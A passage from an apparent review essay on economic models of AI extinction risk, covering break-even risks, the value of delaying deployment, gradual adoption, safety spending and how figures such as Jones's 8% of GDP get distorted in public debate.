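Waiting is worth more than 6.3 as long as w, the share of the total that the wait uses up, is below 40%. At the effective discount rate of 2% that Jones uses, the first 25 years or so make up 40% of the total, compared with the first ten years at 5%. A five-year wait at 2% uses up less than a tenth of the total and is worth 6.45.

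Only the average risk matters in a one-time choice, but the spread of possible risks also matters once the planner can learn. The average risk is 10% in every row of this table.

| Possible risks, equally likely | Value once the planner knows | Longest wait worth making, at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for certain | 6.3 | none |
| 8% or 12% | 6.3 | none |
| 5% or 15% | 6.325 | 4 years |
| 0% or 20% | 6.5 | 25 years |

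In the second row, both risks are below the break-even risk of 14.3%, so the answer would not change the planner's decision to deploy. A planner who adopted Jones's threshold of about 30%, which applies to AI that also halves mortality, would have no reason to wait in any of these cases.

The study may also fail to give an answer. If the planner would then deploy at the average risk, waiting five years in the last case is worthwhile only if the study has at least a 16% chance of success.

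### Gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology has seriously harmful uses. If it does, the chance that a disaster reveals them is about λ each year. Each sector using the technology at that point suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and has a probability η of being unable to switch back.

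In the model, society learns over time whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one lowers the probability μ that it is coming. With the paper's numbers, μ falls from 20% to 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3% after 40. Once a sector adopts the technology, it cannot reverse that decision. The paper suggests, for example, that schools may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

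If the two technologies suit every sector equally well, the planner switches a sector when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη · [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) · Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are the sector's output with the old and the new technology, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, ρ is the discount rate, and d is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and traps the sector. The bracket is a trapped sector's loss from then on, which is the old output it can't return to plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces.

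As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows, so the condition is met in one sector after another, beginning with those that a disaster would harm least. Adoption should therefore be gradual, because sectors that wait can benefit from what society learns without the risk of being locked in. The planner is risk-neutral, so the caution here comes from irreversibility alone, whereas in Jones's models it comes from the curvature of the utility function.

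The next table applies the rule to Acemoglu and Lensman's example, in which the old technology grows by 2% a year, λ is 5%, half the sectors that have switched would be trapped, and damage ranges from one to five times output.

| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors switch | year 18 | year 9 |
| Share using it after 20 years | 3% | 5% |
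| Share using it after 40 years | 78% | 30% |
| All sectors use it | year 43 | year 59 |

The faster technology starts earlier but takes 16 years longer to spread everywhere. One reason is that damage grows with the technology's power, so a sector that cannot stop using a fast-improving technology is harmed more. The other is that most of the benefits of rapid growth lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. In Jones's simple model, by contrast, faster growth always makes a given risk more worth taking.

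This result depends on damage exceeding everything the new technology produces in a sector. Acemoglu and Lensman find that when damage is smaller, faster growth calls for faster adoption, as most people would expect.

Extinction clearly belongs with the large damages, but it fits the rest of the model badly. Keeping AI out of 95% of sectors limits the harm from disinformation or job losses, but it gives much less protection against a system that could kill everyone from within the other 5%. The model also assumes that society survives the disaster, learns from it and retreats where it can. With extinction, any useful warning has to come from something less severe, such as a failed test or a smaller accident.

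### When people learn only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same pace whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of noticing the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI. Society then learns nothing by waiting if nobody uses AI in the meantime.

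Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument for general readers, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess until people use AI in practice. For example, laboratory tests can't show how millions of students will change their habits.

Gans's results are mixed, though people often cite them in favor of adopting AI quickly. The table shows how much of the economy should use AI in the first period of his model, assuming a benefit of 1 from full use, damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and a second period that counts for 90% as much as the first.

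| Chance that AI is harmful | Nobody can learn | Learning by doing, use is reversible | Learning by doing, use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Gans argues that even a pessimist should try AI to learn about its effects, provided people can abandon it later. If they can't, an optimist should hold back somewhat, a mild pessimist should experiment, and a stronger pessimist should stay out. Gans writes mainly about familiar harms, and notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern AI more advanced than the systems now in use.

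If only full deployment could reveal the extinction risk in the running example, waiting would be pointless. The planner would spend the waiting period at 6 and then face the same gamble, so deploying at once for 6.3 would be better. But if a limited trial could show whether the risk was 0% or 20%, the planner could accept up to a 3.1% risk of extinction from the trial itself and still do better than by deploying fully. This works only if testing a weaker or contained system can show how a stronger one will behave.

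In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning. The regulator in their model caps how far a technology may scale up in each period, and moves the cap as evidence arrives from use or with time. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result even if firms know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. They leave open where to set the cap.

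They also write that the 2023 open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months seems premature in hindsight, because stronger systems haven't caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. This is fair evidence about the systems built since then, but weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to look back if it had happened.

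### What delay costs

The 40% limit in the running example is calculated as if humanity were a single person who survives the wait, but many people will die before it ends. Someone with a life expectancy of 40 more years, who faces the same chance of dying each year and doesn't discount the future for any other reason, would accept a wait of up to 20 years, while someone with five years left would accept up to two and a half. Both would accept less delay if AI could also extend their lives. Rivals who refuse to wait could also make the delay useless to everyone.

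Bostrom counts these losses in full and calculates that the best delay is longest when safety research moves at an intermediate pace. If research is very fast, the danger soon falls and a long wait is unnecessary. If it is very slow, waiting does little to reduce the danger, so people might as well have the benefits sooner unless the danger is extreme. Medical progress could also make waiting less deadly. If age-related decline slowed by 90% without superintelligence, people could wait 50 years with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten.

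A delay is reversible only if someone eventually ends it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, propose a treaty with no end date, although according to Bostrom they seem to want superintelligence built eventually. A planner who doubted that such a treaty would ever end should value it closer to 6, the value of never deploying, than to 6.5.

### Whether time brings knowledge

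Delay can help people learn how dangerous AI is, and it can give researchers time to make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a formula for the second benefit:

value of a month's pause = m · A − h

A month's pause gives safety research time to remove a fraction of the danger ahead, but existing models still pose a danger during that month. Gan's scenario, which runs for 18 months at full speed, starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A one-month pause at the start lowers this to about 72%. Near the end of the 18 months, a pause increases the risk, because the models already running are dangerous and little future danger is left for the research to reduce.

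As in Gan's earlier model, m is a forecaster's judgment, not a measurement. An early pause would still reduce the risk somewhat if research were one-fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes, because the first models in the scenario are fairly safe. But a regulator can promise both a low monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year only if research is at least 57% as productive as assumed.

Bostrom favors developing AI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years once the system is finished, because he expects safety research to advance fastest when people can study that system. Gan tested this and found that a late pause is clearly better only if stronger models make research more productive and early findings also lose much of their value as AI changes. Under those assumptions, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from the beginning to the ninth month.

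Testing the finished system could also show whether it is safe enough to use. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails any one test 20% of the time. In the running example, a single test would raise the planner's score only from 6.3 to 6.34, a fifth of the gain from full knowledge. Ten independent tests would provide nearly nine-tenths of that gain. Real tests may all miss the same problems, in which case ten would reveal little more than one.

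If development continues while governments wait for evidence, each generation of models may get less study before the next one replaces it, because AI models help with the research that produces their successors. In Gan's scenario, development speeds up so much that half of the progress and three quarters of the danger fall in the last three months of an 18-month period. AI could also speed up safety research. Amodei argues that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan calls this a reason for optimism but not a number a regulator can rely on.

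Research that makes AI safer also does not necessarily reveal how dangerous AI is. Researchers could develop much better safeguards and still not know whether a system has no risk of causing a catastrophe or a 20% risk, which is what the planner in the running example is waiting to learn.

### A fault in the first models

Jones named delay among the things his 2023 paper leaves out, so he would probably accept the objection. Lashkari also raised the objection and proposed a model in which the planner makes a new decision every period, and each decision affects both the danger and what people know when they next decide. Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo also responded to a model that ignores learning by proposing one that includes it.

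The correction can be large. Suppose the risk is either zero or twice its average, and waiting five years would show which. In the running example, the highest average risk at which the planner should deploy immediately falls from 14.3% to 7.8%. A government that used the first figure would deploy immediately at average risks between 7.8% and 14.3%, when it should wait.

Formal models also show where the economists disagree. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn without using AI, while Gans assumes that they learn only by using it, so both results can be right. Critics can fairly reply that this replaces one unmeasured number, the risk of extinction, with another, the chance that five years of study will settle the question. But the planner only needs to judge whether that chance is above 16%, which may be easier than estimating the risk of extinction.

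The assumption that the planner will act on what it learns is harder to defend. Bostrom stresses that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A company that would deploy its AI even after a failed test gains no option value by waiting. Waiting five years only delays the same gamble and makes it worth slightly less.

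## Whether the benefits and the dangers come as one package

In Jones's simple model, even a planner who has waited and learned has only one crude choice, which is how intensively to use AI. That choice sets both how rich people become and how likely they are to die. At 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, each further 10% gain in consumption comes with another 1% chance of extinction, whether the AI is searching for new drugs or designing its own successor.

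Jones argues on the first page of the working paper that the benefits and the dangers are "correlated", because the world in which AI transforms living standards is also the one in which it seems most likely to threaten human existence. An AI that could do little more than draft emails would be too weak to make anyone 55 times richer or to kill anyone. This is a good reason to expect powerful AI to be dangerous, but the model depends on the stronger claim that people who have powerful AI can't take some of its benefits without a proportional share of the danger. Jones didn't assume this in an earlier growth model from 2016. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that inventors in that model can choose between conventional technology and safety technology.

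### What the single switch hides

Suppose AI comes in two kinds. The safer kind adds 6 percentage points to annual growth and carries an annual extinction risk of 0.1%. The riskier kind adds 4 points and carries a risk of 0.9%. Together they give Jones's figures of 10% growth and 1% risk, a ratio of 10. The planner starts the AI if this ratio is above 6, the present value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. The package therefore passes, but the riskier kind alone has a ratio of 4.4 and fails.

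The table shows the planner's best choice at γ = 2.

| What the planner can use | Growth divided by annual risk | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the package | 10 | 1.57 | 4.4% | 6.08 |
| Only the riskier kind | 4.4 | 1 (never start) | 0% | 6 |
| Either kind separately | 60 (safer kind) | 8.7 | 3.5% | 6.64 |

A planner who can separate the safer kind from the riskier kind never uses the riskier one. People end up almost nine times as rich as today, instead of 57% richer with the package, and the total risk is smaller. Even if the safer kind by itself added only 1 percentage point of growth instead of 6, the planner would do exactly as well as with the package.

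That last result is too favorable to the safer kind, because the simple model ignores how long growth takes. The next table uses Jones's richer model, which includes that time, to calculate the break-even risk for AI that raises growth to 10%, depending on how fast the economy would grow without that AI. The first column uses Jones's assumption of 2%, and the other two show the results if a safer kind of AI would raise growth to 4% or 6% anyway.

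| Curvature γ | 2% growth otherwise | 4% growth otherwise | 6% growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 36% | 27% | 18% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Jones compares dangerous AI with no AI, which makes the risk look more worthwhile than it would if a safer version were available. At γ = 2, a safer AI that just doubled growth would halve the risk worth taking for the remaining benefit. If it brought 6% growth, it would provide three quarters of the dangerous AI's benefit, and the remaining quarter would justify an additional one-time risk of only 1.2%.

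### Proposals for separating them

The oldest proposal of this kind is differential technological development, which means developing protective technologies sooner and dangerous ones later. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a version that would delay advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology together while funding AI safety and biosafety. Delaying AI alone could leave humanity to face the other dangers first. The paper concedes that countries may struggle to coordinate such a policy. It argues that delaying only AI for an extra year might still help, as AI is probably the most dangerous of the three to develop.

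Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls a related idea defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he wants technology to advance quickly, with priority for technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them do harm. Andrew Leigh makes a similar argument in the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, where he models the probability of extinction as a function of two stocks, dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Companies can sell capability, but much of the benefit of defense goes to rivals and future generations, so markets produce too little defense. Leigh therefore sees the problem as the "composition of innovation" rather than innovation itself. On pandemics, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) suggests that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make it easier to engineer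 pathogens may well lower the risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

Other proposals divide AI by capability. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* adds that AI tools could still help people flourish and solve pressing problems. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. If the utility function puts a ceiling on well-being, it gives this proposal some support, because a planner then loses relatively little by stopping early.

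One of the 2026 models, Gan's, lets the ratio of benefit to danger vary without dividing AI into kinds. In one policy it examines, a lab concentrates on safety research first and then carries out the same development it would otherwise have done immediately. By then this takes a smaller share of the lab's computing power, because the total has grown. Customers get nothing for the first two years, but over five years they lose only 13% of the value of the AI's services, and the risk of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%. Like Gan's other results, these percentages depend on a forecaster's judgment, but they show that the same AI can carry very different risks depending on what its developers do first.

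### Why the package may not come apart

The idea that a technology's benefits and dangers are hard to separate is older than AI research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that invention and development are "hardly separable from underlying scientific inquiry". He thought people would have to adapt to new dangers as they arose.

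Recent results in mathematics strengthen the objection. Williams reported that the mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 worked with Claude, a general-purpose model that also writes software. If the abilities that solve scientific problems are the same ones that let an AI plan, write code and pursue goals, a ban on general systems would also prevent much of the science. Protein folding, the first AI achievement listed in Jones's 2023 paper, is an example on the other side, because the breakthrough came from AlphaFold, a system that Google DeepMind built for that task.

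Specialized systems can also lead to general ones. Gan's scenario starts at the point where AI can do all of a programmer's work. Because AI research consists largely of programming, such a system speeds up work on its own successors. At full speed, AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task follows 18 months later.

A specialized system isn't necessarily safe either. Leigh describes biological design tools that explore mutations and predict which variants will escape the immune system. A vaccine developer and a terrorist could both use that information. Language models make expert knowledge easier to get, while these narrower tools make the engineering easier, so removing only the general models would leave part of the danger in place.

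These objections weaken proposals that sort AI by purpose more than those that sort it by capability. Claude's mathematical work shows that general models can produce large benefits, but not that people need superintelligence to get them. A capability limit, however, may last only as long as someone enforces it, because a model just below the limit may already be able to help build one above it, and rivals may pursue the riskier kind of AI anyway.

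### Safety measures that also slow AI

The same difficulty affects the choice between making AI safer and using less of it. Jones treats these options in two separate models, but Lashkari doubts that they are separate choices, since most of the safety measures that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 would also affect how AI develops. For example, requiring a system to pass certain tests before release would mean paying for the tests and also forgoing growth during the delay.

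Suppose AI would bring 10% growth at a one-time extinction risk of 5%. At γ = 2 the break-even risk is 4.9%, so the planner refuses the AI. Rules requiring testing then reduce growth to 8% and the risk to 4%. The break-even risk for 8% growth is 4.4%, so the planner now accepts the AI, despite the slower growth. The simple growth model can't produce this result, because using less AI in that model reduces growth and risk in the same proportion. The spending model would include the lower risk but leave out the lost growth.

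Even research that aims only at safety competes with AI development for resources. Gan points out that computing power used for safety can't also serve customers or improve the most advanced models. In Lashkari's own proposal, society divides a single budget each period among consumption, AI development and safety, and the last two together determine what happens next. This describes the choice better, but it requires an estimate of how each kind of spending affects the other's results, which nobody has.

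### When growth also pays for protection

Trammell and Aschenbrenner question the fixed ratio in another way, by letting growth pay for protection as well as raise the risk. In their model, the level of technology, A, sets the most that people could consume, and x is the share of this that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by banning risky methods of production or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. The annual risk of catastrophe is

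δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α sets how strongly technology raises the risk, and β sets how strongly sacrifice reduces it. In their numerical example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the entire gain, the risk doubles. If they keep consumption where it was and put the entire gain into safety, x halves and so does the risk.

Early on, extra consumption is valuable and the future is worth only a modest amount, so the planner sacrifices no consumption for safety and the risk rises with technology. Later, people have less use for extra consumption and more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the theory that pollution first rises and then falls as countries grow rich. The risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving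 indefinitely only if γ is above 1.

Their example uses a γ of 1.5 and a present risk of 0.1% a year. The risk nearly doubles by about the middle of this century and then declines. In the long run, technology would allow consumption to grow by 2% a year, but it grows by only 0.8% because people put more and more of the gain into safety. Humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe from now on is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise this by 0.7 percentage points, since people would skip ten dangerous years.

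In this version of the model, the danger comes from technologies that already exist. Jones's models concern the danger of developing new ones, where each step carries the same risk however quickly people take it. Speed then doesn't affect the total risk, and only taking fewer steps reduces it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that such models treat stagnation as perfectly safe. The revision's own conclusion, quoted in 2PM's business commentary *Strategy* (2026), is more qualified. If experiments become more dangerous when many happen at once, faster growth increases the risk from experiments, and the safest growth rate may be finite. But that rate is above zero as long as existing technologies pose any danger.

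An invented example shows how the two dangers combine. Suppose existing technologies carry a risk of 0.1% a year, and new experiments add 0.01% times the square of the growth rate in percent. At 1% growth, technology takes about 100 years to advance 2.7-fold, and the annual risks over that time add up to 11%. At 10% growth, the same advance takes ten years, and the risks again add up to 11%. The total is lowest, at 6.3%, when growth is about 3.2%. An economy growing more slowly than that can speed up towards 3.2% and reduce the danger as it does so, which means it doesn't face Jones's dilemma. But AI that brought 10% growth would put the economy far above the safest rate in this example.

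The case for growth also requires safety measures to keep pace with dangerous technology. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and humanity's chance of long-term survival drops to zero. They assume that the planner always chooses the best level of safety, and they acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. Shulman and Thornley argue that actual policy is far from that level. Nobody has measured α or β, and a society that moved to safer technologies would in effect lower α.

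The model therefore supports speeding up technology in general much more than it supports speeding up AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner favor measures against existential risk if these are well targeted and barely slow general progress. A limit on the most dangerous kind of AI could meet both conditions if the rest of AI can advance without that kind.

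## How model results gain authority in public debate

Most people who hear that society should spend 8% of GDP on AI safety will never read the model behind the figure. Critics warn that people may find such a number more convincing than the evidence warrants, and may leave out its conditions when they repeat it. The second danger is easier to check, because journalists, economists and a government minister have retold two of Jones's results.

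### The one-in-three risk

The one-in-three result in the 2023 working paper requires log utility and an annual extinction risk of 1%, a figure Jones made up as an illustration. In its notes on the earlier lecture, Markus' Academy attributes the choice to a social planner with log utility.

The May 2024 article that SIEPR republished from Stanford's business school omits the planner from Jones's model. The journalist Dave Gilson writes that Jones found "people would accept a substantial chance that AI would end humanity". Jones did not survey anyone, but derived the result from a formula whose only evidence about real people is what they pay to avoid small risks. Gilson introduces the made-up 1% with "Let's assume". The 40 years reads like a forecast period, but in the paper it is how long the planner chooses to run the AI.

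Gilson kept several conditions. He names log utility, reports that doubling the risk means never starting the AI, and ends with Jones's caution that the results neither predict nor prescribe anything. Jones is also partly responsible for the change of subject, since he writes in the paper about how much risk "society is willing to bear". A reader could still come away with a false belief about public opinion.

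### The 8% budget

The 8% figure is the average recommended budget across the ten million simulations in the 2025 paper on safety spending. In a third of those simulations, the recommended budget was zero.

Impatient_Longtermist (2025) summarized the paper for an effective altruism forum in October, in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude). *Future-proofing*, in the Indian newspaper DT Next, is a reprint of a New York Times article from November. Gilson (2026) returned to the subject for Stanford in January, and the Australian minister Andrew Leigh cited the paper in a May 2026 lecture that the Treasury published. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the version for a conference book, omits the 8% figure from its abstract.

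| Version | Main figure, % of GDP a year | Simulations that recommend no spending | Mentions that the budget depends on how well spending works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, results | average of 8.1% | 33.1% | yes |
| Jones, introduction | average above 8% | mentions such cases, gives no share | yes |
| Jones, conclusion | more than 8% | no mention | yes |
| Jones, abstract of the chapter | at least 1% in most cases | no mention | yes |
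| Impatient_Longtermist | 1–8% | no mention | no |
| DT Next | average of 8% | mentions such cases, gives no share | yes |
| Gilson | slightly more than 8% | about one-third | yes |
| Leigh | above 8% | no mention | no |

Leigh and the forum post each cite Jones's paper directly, so they are separate readings of one text, and the conditions were not dropped one at a time as the figure was repeated. Gilson reported the third with no spending three months after the forum post had left it out.

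Some of the loss began in Jones's paper. Its conclusion describes a case in which money can remove half the risk and a year's GDP would remove half of that, and then puts the best budget at "stunningly, more than 8%". But those are the baseline assumptions, and the model's best budget under them is 15.8%. The 8.1% is the average over all the simulations, in a column that Jones labels "selfish baseline". Leigh follows that label when he says the figure is above 8% in Jones's "baseline selfish calibration", which makes an average over millions of simulations sound like the result of one carefully chosen set of assumptions. Leigh is more careful than Jones about the 1% budget, saying that "some calibrations" justify it, whereas Jones says most do.

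The Times article says that spending at least 1% was justified in "almost every scenario". This is true of the dozen individual cases in Jones's table, where recommended spending is always above 5%, but it reaches 1% in only 65.1% of the simulations. The article also says that spending a lot would be a mistake if the risk is low or if nothing can reduce it. Treating either condition as sufficient is closer to the formula than Jones's own introduction, which combines the two.

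The forum post presents the average as the top of a range and puts the bottom at 1% instead of zero. Its dollar figures also don't match its percentages. It equates 1% of GDP with $290 billion, which would make 8% about $2.3 trillion, but it gives $1.5 trillion. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* noticed that the summary left out how much risk reduction each dollar buys, and worried that spending $100 billion a year could make matters worse.

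Other retellings changed the strength of Jones's claim. Jones writes in the abstract that spending at least 1% "can be justified". SIEPR's *An economist asked, how much should we spend*, a one-line notice of the Times article, says the research is about how much the government "would have to spend". Gans writes in *I think we will be ok* that Jones "demonstrated" that society should be willing to pay $100 billion to reduce the risk significantly. On Jones's baseline curve, that sum would lower a 1% risk by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

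None of these writers mentions that the baseline budget falls to zero when the cost of all ten years of spending is counted. That matters more than any condition missing from the retellings. Mistakes in this kind of work can go unnoticed for a long time. Houlden, who extended Jones's first model in 2024, reported in August 2025 that the code behind a table of optimal pauses had contained an error.

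### Why numbers persuade

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts turn vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers", which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

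A number can also become more exact without any new evidence. Early in his lecture, Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. Later he restates it as 17%, compares it with Ord's 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and concludes that these two dangers make up about three-quarters of the total risk. The arithmetic is correct, but all three inputs are Ord's own judgments.

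Robert Pindyck made a similar complaint about the combined models of the economy and climate that economists use to estimate the damage from an additional ton of carbon dioxide. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called them "close to useless" for policy analysis, because arbitrary inputs such as the discount rate have huge effects on the results and their damage formulas have no basis in theory or data. The same could be said of Jones's assumptions about what safety spending achieves. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, warned that such models can lead policymakers to see scientific legitimacy where there is none.

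A common remedy for unknown inputs is to give each one a range, run the model many times with random values and report the spread. Pindyck argues that this "would buy us nothing", and Jones does it with ten million simulations. Pindyck is right about the average, which is no better supported than the ranges Jones chose. But the simulations also showed that a third of the input combinations lead to no spending, which a reader could not have learned from the baseline case. Pindyck doesn't object to all formal work on catastrophes. He and Ian Martin wrote models of how to value them, which Jones's papers cite.

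Paul Pfleiderer, a finance economist at Stanford, is more concerned with how people use a model after its author has finished. In his account, quoted by Foss (2014) in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, an economist builds a "bookshelf model", whose terms resemble things in the real world and whose assumptions are not unrealistic enough to be dismissed at once. The economist may only want to explore what follows from the assumptions. Other people then report that the economist has shown the conclusion to be true, and apply it to policy. If someone challenges the assumptions, defenders reply that every model simplifies. Pfleiderer calls such a model a chameleon because people treat it as a description of the world until someone criticizes it, and then as a mere exercise. He wants economists to check a model's assumptions against what they know about the world before using it to give advice.

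Gans's word "demonstrated" fits this account well. Jones's 2023 model began as a bookshelf model, since he wrote that he was not trying to give a sharp answer about shutting AI down. But Jones himself used the spending model to conclude that society is very likely spending too little on safety. Anyone applying Pfleiderer's check to that model would have to start with the effectiveness of safety spending, for which Jones has no data.

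Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (2020; first published in 1995) traces the prestige of numbers in public life to pressures on officials, rather than to the success of numbers in the natural sciences, which is the usual explanation. Officials whose judgment others distrust can defend themselves by pointing to a calculation. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed strict rules for comparing the costs and benefits of dams and other water projects when powerful opponents challenged its decisions. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, adds that people use numbers to separate what they accept as safe from what they believe is dangerous. A break-even risk from a model of existential AI risk can be used in the same way.

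Impatient_Longtermist values this effect, calling mainstream economics a powerful means of "legitimation" and suggesting that Jones's use of standard government figures may persuade people with access to policy. The post also repeats a remark attributed to the economist Tyler Cowen, that he would start listening to people worried about AI when they published a paper in a top economics journal showing that the risk is real. Jones's models take the risk as an input, so they can't show that it is real.

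Experts may also give a result more credit than its inputs justify. Chevalier begins her comment on Jones's paper by writing that its core takeaway "seems incontrovertible", then questions the value of life used to calculate the budget. She also asks how the public could judge whether policymakers are spending enough when the probability of disaster is subjective.

AlgorithmWatch is a group that studies the social effects of automated systems. Its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* objects that such calculations look neutral but favor harms that are easy to count over injustice or the loss of rights. Much of the paper is directed at people who give enormous weight to future generations. That part doesn't apply to the 8% figure, which was calculated without giving future generations any weight. The objection about rights does apply, because the spending model doesn't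 account for a future in which people survive but have no rights.

### Support for opposite causes

A company that wants to build AI quickly could quote the one-in-three result, and a group that wants more safety research could quote the 8%. The results are compatible, since the first is about how much to use AI and the second is about how much to spend on making it safer.

The same planner could support both the one-in-three result and a large safety budget. Jones used log utility for the first and a γ of 2 for the second. With log utility in the spending model, the baseline budget rises from 15.8% to about 18% of GDP, because giving up a large share of consumption hurts less. Quoting only one result therefore gives a misleading impression of how this planner regards extinction.

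Writers can also use the same number to introduce an argument its author might not expect. Gans cites the $100 billion before arguing that superintelligent AI would have little reason to kill people. He reasons that people would find the AI too valuable to threaten, so it would not need to defend itself.

### Use by governments and courts

In 2010, US agencies began basing their dollar value for carbon emissions on three of the climate models that Pindyck criticized. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld the Energy Department's use of that value in efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators.

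Neither Jones nor the economists and journalists who retold his results name a government or court that has relied on such a model for a decision about AI. Leigh comes closest to official use, but he said he was not advocating a single policy and acknowledged that the probabilities may be impossible to specify. By September 2025, six months after Jones circulated the spending paper, the 8% figure had attracted attention but had not led to more funding. Chevalier reported that month that Congress and the President had maintained funding for asteroid defense in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

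### Words and caveats

Defenders of numerical estimates can reply that verbal estimates mislead people too. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials responsible, later asked colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

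Khan's remark also supports this reply. If she had only called herself a techno-optimist, nobody would have learned that she meant a 15% chance of doom. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's short public statement on extinction risk, but they praise it for being blunt. However, the statement gives no probability, so readers have to guess how large a danger the signers see.

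Another defense is that Jones stated the caveats. Narayanan and Kapoor hold policymakers responsible for misusing forecasts, and ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence. Jones meets that standard, since he reports in the spending paper's results that spending nothing is optimal in 33.1% of cases. The defense is stronger for the 2023 paper, because Jones says in its introduction that he can't give an exact answer. In the introduction to the spending paper, he calls the 8% average "stunning" and mentions the cases for spending nothing without saying how common they are. Gilson could have included the 33.1% figure by adding one sentence.

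### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that critics who oppose restrictions on AI rely on a low estimate of the risk, though they seem to. They argue that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Advocates justify restrictions with high risk estimates, so they must defend those estimates, including against the suspicion that they are inflated. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the possibility that the estimates are too low as outside the discussion, but they would scrutinize low estimates just as closely if anyone used those to justify restrictions.

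This argument rebuts the charge of relying on a hidden estimate. A person can insist that the police need evidence to search a house without having an opinion on the odds that it contains a bomb. But Narayanan and Kapoor still need to justify their own forecast that restrictions would increase the danger.

The principle also works best when an activity doesn't restrict other people's freedom. If an AI might kill bystanders, the belief that it is safe enough to build is controversial too, and the people exposed to it could reasonably reject it. For much the same reason, governments require the builder of a nuclear power plant to show that it is safe. Releasing an AI model for anyone to download resembles publishing a book in some ways and operating a hazardous plant in others, so the principle alone doesn't determine who should have to prove what.

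If the evidence can't settle the matter, the risk must be below the break-even level of 14.3% for always approving the AI in the running example to give better results on average than always refusing it. Anyone who defends the burden of proof because it leads to good outcomes therefore needs an estimate of the risk. It can be defended without one as a matter of rights, but its defenders then have to accept that it may sometimes lead to disaster.

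A commenter on their essay proposed a more balanced test, under which a policy should do some good whether the risk is negligible or high. A permanent ban on advanced AI would probably fail this test if the risk is negligible, and unrestricted development would fail it if the risk is high.

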